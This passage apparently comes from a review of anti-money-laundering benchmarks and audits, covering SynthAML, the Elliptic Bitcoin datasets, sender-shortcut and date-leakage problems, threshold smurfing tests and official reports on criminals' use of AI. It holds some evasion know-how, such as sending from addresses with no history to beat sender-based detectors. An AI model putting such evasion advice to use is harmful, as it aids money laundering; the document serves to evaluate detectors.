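To build SynthAML, Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023), in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, fitted a statistical model to 20,000 real alerts from Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. They then generated 20,000 artificial alerts with more than 16 million transactions. The label records whether a bank officer reported the alert to the authorities or dismissed it. About 17% of the alerts are labelled "reported", far more than at real banks.

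SynthAML is a poor test of evasion. It doesn't identify the other party to a transaction, so there is no transaction network for graph methods to analyze. Every client in it had also already set off an alert, so it can't show whether a disguise would prevent one. It is more useful for choosing between classifiers. Logistic regression, which did best on the artificial data, came close to the best score when the researchers trained and tested all six classifiers on real alerts (a ROC area of 0.748 against 0.756). But training it on the artificial alerts instead of the real ones cut its score on real alerts to 0.645.

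The Elliptic datasets contain real Bitcoin transactions. According to *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026), investigators at Elliptic, a blockchain analysis company, labelled a transaction by working out which known entity was behind it. Payments sent by scams or darknet markets are labelled illicit, and those sent by exchanges are labelled licit. Elliptic++ adds labels for individual addresses. Elliptic2 labels small networks of payments, which are suspicious if they lead from an illicit source to a legitimate service.

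| Dataset | Origin | Who set the labels | Share labelled as crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLWorld | simulation | the simulator | 1 in 807 to 1 in 1,750 transactions |
| SynthAML | statistical model of one bank's alerts | bank officers | about 17% of alerts |
| Elliptic | real Bitcoin transactions | Elliptic's investigators | 9.8% of labelled transactions |
| Elliptic++ (addresses) | the same transactions | derived from the transaction labels | 5.4% of labelled addresses |
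| Elliptic2 | real Bitcoin payment networks | Elliptic | 2.3% of labelled networks |

The percentages for Elliptic leave out the 77% of transactions with no label, which probably include crimes nobody has identified. The attributions also rely on grouping addresses by owner, so labels can be false when addresses with different owners are grouped together, an error that also worries courts.

### Detectors that recognise the sender

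In Elliptic2, as in Elliptic, the label depends on who sent the money. A detector could therefore score well by memorising criminal senders without learning how laundered money moves. *Who Sent It or How It Moved?* (Uddin, November 2026), an audit, tested this with a simple lookup that never examines the payment network itself. For each sender in a network, the lookup finds the share of that sender's other networks in the training data that were suspicious. The highest share becomes the network's score.

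Uddin compared the lookup with gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. The first comparison used a random split of the data, and the second kept criminal senders out of the training data as far as possible. The table gives the PR-AUC.

| Dataset and detector | Random division | Senders held out |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic2: chance | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| Elliptic2: sender lookup | 0.954 | 0.413 |
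| Elliptic2: gradient boosting, all features | 0.975 | 0.746 |
| Elliptic2: gradient boosting, no sender information | 0.619 | 0.186 |
| Elliptic++: chance | 0.098 | 0.105 |
| Elliptic++: sender history | 0.340 | 0.107 |
| Elliptic++: gradient boosting, all features | 0.986 | 0.892 |

On Elliptic2, the lookup came close to the best published result of about 0.97 because 91% of the suspicious test networks had a sender that had also fed a suspicious network in training. Uddin's rebuilt version of the published detector, RevClassify, scored 0.966, but its score dropped to 0.126 when it was given only the receivers. The movement of money inside a network helped identify laundering, but gradient boosting without sender information scored only about six times chance when the senders were new.

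The shortcut hardly mattered on Elliptic++ because the dataset treats each address as a separate sender, and people often use an address only a few times. Fewer than half of the test transactions had a sending address that also appeared in training. Grouping the addresses by owner might make the shortcut matter again, but Uddin didn't test this.

The score of 0.892 for Elliptic++ may still be too high. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier audit, which found that many of the original transaction features summarise an address's activity over a period that includes the test data. Keeping the senders apart doesn't remove this information about the future. When Uddin trained on earlier transactions and tested on later ones, the score was 0.808. Results with held-out senders also varied a lot, ranging on Elliptic++ from 0.750 to 0.981 depending on which senders were in the test set.

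A detector that relies on the sender may look more robust in an attack experiment than it is. Rerouting money within an Elliptic2 network, as Heijmans and colleagues did with simulated payments, would probably do little to lower the score the detector gives that network. But a launderer could get around the detector by sending from addresses with no history.

Using new addresses wouldn't completely hide criminals. Gradient boosting still scored 0.746 on mostly unseen senders, apparently because it had learned what kinds of entity tend to be criminal. Ranking networks by the share of their senders that were new scored 0.462, far above chance, but this method is probably worthless in practice because many honest Bitcoin users have new addresses. It works in the benchmark because the honest networks there mostly receive money from a few large services that also appear in training.

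### Elliptic++ without information from the future

The other November audit examined Elliptic++ addresses. Elmougy and Liu, who created the dataset, had reported that a random forest identified illicit addresses with an F1 score of 0.845. Liang and colleagues found two problems. The published split didn't separate training and test addresses by date, and the features covered each address's whole history in the dataset, including activity after a detector would have had to classify it.

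Liang and colleagues worked out how to compute the 55 features from the public ledger, since the dataset comes with only verbal descriptions of them. Their versions matched the published values for at least 99.9% of addresses. They then trained on addresses that first appeared before the end of March 2017 and tested on later ones.

| Classifier | Original division | Divided by date | Divided by date, rebuilt features |
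|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, F1 | 0.846 | 0.257 | 0.291 |
| Random forest, recall | 78.7% | 19.6% | 22.8% |
| Logistic regression, F1 | 0.110 | 0.288 | 0.285 |

Almost all of the loss came from splitting the data by date. Rebuilding the features changed them for only 1.45% of training addresses, and the random forest's small gain was about as large as the variation between training runs. The random forest seems to be good at recognising addresses that resemble others from the same few weeks, but it lost this advantage over logistic regression when it had to classify addresses from later dates.

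All of these scores use a cut-off of 0.5, which may no longer have suited the later data, so part of the loss might come from the cut-off. The test period also includes the closure of a darknet market, which changed criminal behaviour without anyone training a model to evade detection. Earlier researchers found that all their detectors did poorly after the closure. An evasion experiment that starts from the score of 0.846 would therefore measure the damage to a detector that may already have stopped working.

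### Breaking a laundering chain by removing addresses

In *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (October 2026), Li and Laux examined how easily investigators could break up laundering on Elliptic++. An ordinary graph link joins two accounts, but a Bitcoin transaction can have many senders and receivers, so they used a directed hypergraph, in which one link joins all of the input addresses to all of the output addresses. They looked for chains that led from an illicit address through one, two or three unlabelled addresses to a licit one.

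They used a classifier to estimate how likely each unlabelled address was to be illicit, removed the riskiest address in each chain, and checked whether another chain of the same length still joined the two ends.

| Unlabelled addresses in the chain | Chains found | Broken by removing the riskiest address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,331 | 98.3% |
| 2 | 20,452 | 86.4% |
| 3 | 57,509 | 90.1% |

These tests measure how easily the chains break, not how easily the detector fails. Li and Laux conclude that excluding the owners of a limited number of wallets could disrupt laundering, but three features of the experiment make this too optimistic. The launderer never responds, although creating a replacement address costs almost nothing. The data are 49 separate snapshots, each covering less than about three hours, so they contain no route that takes a day. The experiment doesn't compare the results with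 removing an address at random, so it doesn't show that the risk estimates helped.

The estimates are also doubtful. Li and Laux say they trained on earlier data and tested on later data. But before they added their own features, their scores for logistic regression and the random forest matched those Elmougy and Liu had published to three decimal places. Liang and colleagues got a far lower score for the random forest when they divided the data by date, so Li and Laux's classifier probably had an easier test than a split by date.

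### Assumptions that favour one side

The attackers in these experiments also differ from real ones. Some differences make attacks look more dangerous than they are, and others make detectors look more effective than they are.

| Assumption | Example | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows the detector or its rules | GANfather, Heijmans and colleagues | the attack |
| New accounts and links cost nothing | MonTi | the attack |
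| A payment can go elsewhere without changing later payments | Heijmans and colleagues | the attack |
| Nobody investigates once a payment has passed | most experiments | the attack |
| The detector sees the payments of every bank | most experiments on AMLWorld | the detector |
| Fraud that the detector missed comes back with a correct label | Wang and Wellman | the detector |
| The attacker doesn't respond to the detector | Clark | the detector |
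| The same criminals appear in training and test data | Elliptic2 | the detector |

The assumption that accounts are free may be the one that most favors a laundering attack. In AMLWorld, for example, criminals own or control every account they use. A real gang has to open the accounts or recruit and pay mules, any of whom might talk to the police. Using more accounts therefore adds expense and risk, and none of the attackers' loss functions includes either.

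Criminals rarely have full knowledge of a detector, though some may gain it with help from inside a bank. Jensen and colleagues, who built SynthAML, cite several cases of such help and argue that banks should design their systems assuming that attackers will know how they work.

The attack experiments leave out human investigators, which favors both the attacker and the detector. They ignore that a victim's complaint or a police inquiry can expose an account the detector passed. They also count every correct alert as a success for the detector, although a busy officer may dismiss it.

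Seeing transactions from all banks helps a detector a great deal. When Altman and colleagues tested the 30 busiest banks in two of the simulated datasets, detectors generally scored higher when the banks pooled their transactions than when each bank used only its own. Real banks mostly can't pool their transactions, so most of the experiments on AMLWorld probably overstate what a single bank would detect.

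### Do launderers know the thresholds?

There is a little evidence on what real launderers know. In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025) tested whether clients of Spar Nord were splitting large transactions to stay under the bank's secret alert thresholds, a practice called smurfing. If launderers knew a threshold, there should be more transactions than expected just below it and fewer just above.

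The 2023 version of the study explains the method. The researchers sorted transactions into bands by size and fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold, to estimate what the distribution would look like without smurfing. If $n_i$ is the actual share of transactions in band $i$ and $\hat n_i$ is the share that the curve predicts, the estimate of smurfing is

$$\zeta=\sum_{\text{just below}}(n_i-\hat n_i)+\sum_{\text{just above}}(\hat n_i-n_i)$$

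A value clearly above zero suggests that somebody knows the threshold. In simulations, the method always detected smurfing when launderers split 0.5% of transactions. When they split only 0.1%, it usually worked on a dataset of 250,000 transactions but failed on a dataset of 50,000.

On the bank's real transactions from 2019, the researchers made five estimates for two types of transaction, each with its own threshold. Only one estimate was positive, at 0.12%, and its lower confidence limit was just below zero. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence of smurfing or of leaked thresholds.

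The result is more convincing for the more common type of transaction. For the other type, one estimate was −3.2%, with a lower limit of −3.6%. The amount of smurfing can't be negative, so the curve must have fitted badly, and an error that large could hide smurfing at the levels tested in the simulations. After the bank abolished this threshold, the distribution of transactions didn't change significantly. But this type had only about 4,000 transactions a month, so comparing single months would probably miss any difference smaller than about three percentage points.

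The test also looks only for people who stay just under a threshold, so it can't detect a launderer who knows the threshold and keeps well below it, or one who moves money in a way the threshold doesn't cover. Jensen and colleagues say the result raises confidence in the bank's controls but cannot prove that they are effective. Still, if launderers at this bank weren't exploiting a single threshold, it seems unlikely that many had a working copy of a whole detector.

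### What official reports say about criminals and AI

Most documented criminal uses of AI involve deception. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, studied the subject in *Horizon Scan Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (December 2025). Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Releases AI and Deepfakes Horizon Scan* (2026) summarises two of its findings. Criminals use deepfakes (artificial images, voices or videos of people) to pass banks' identity checks. They also combine real and invented personal details into synthetic identities that can open accounts. The FATF study covers both current and potential risks, so not everything in it has already happened. *FATF Publications* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Law, passed the warning on to the dealers that the ministry regulates.

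Police agencies describe a similar pattern. Europol's 2026 assessment of internet crime found that criminals increasingly use generative AI to tailor scams to their victims and automate fraud, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy*. INTERPOL reported in 2026 that fraud using AI is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, and that AI agents can plan and run a whole fraud campaign, from choosing targets to demanding a ransom. These findings concern taking money from victims, not hiding it from a bank afterwards.

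*Europol Warns Criminal Networks Are Embracing AI* (Jackson, 2025) lists money laundering among the criminal uses of AI that Europol found. In TLT's *FATF Horizon Scan*, the law firm's head of risk and financial crime says that organised networks "automate multi-stage laundering". But a program that splits a sum and sends it through ten accounts on a fixed plan would fit that description, even if it never learned from the bank's reactions how to evade detection.

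There appears to be no publicly documented case of criminals training a GAN, or any other model, to get past a bank's transaction monitoring. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. A bank would see accounts that seemed to behave normally, and even if it later discovered the laundering, it couldn't tell from the payments whether a model or a person had planned them. To find out, investigators would probably have to seize the software or find somebody willing to describe it.

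Deepfakes could still make the evasion experiments more realistic. Attacks such as MonTi assume that an attacker can create as many accounts as needed, but identity checks are supposed to prevent this. If criminals can pass those checks cheaply with artificial faces and invented identities, a gang could afford many more accounts to hide its payments in, whether or not it uses a generator to plan them.
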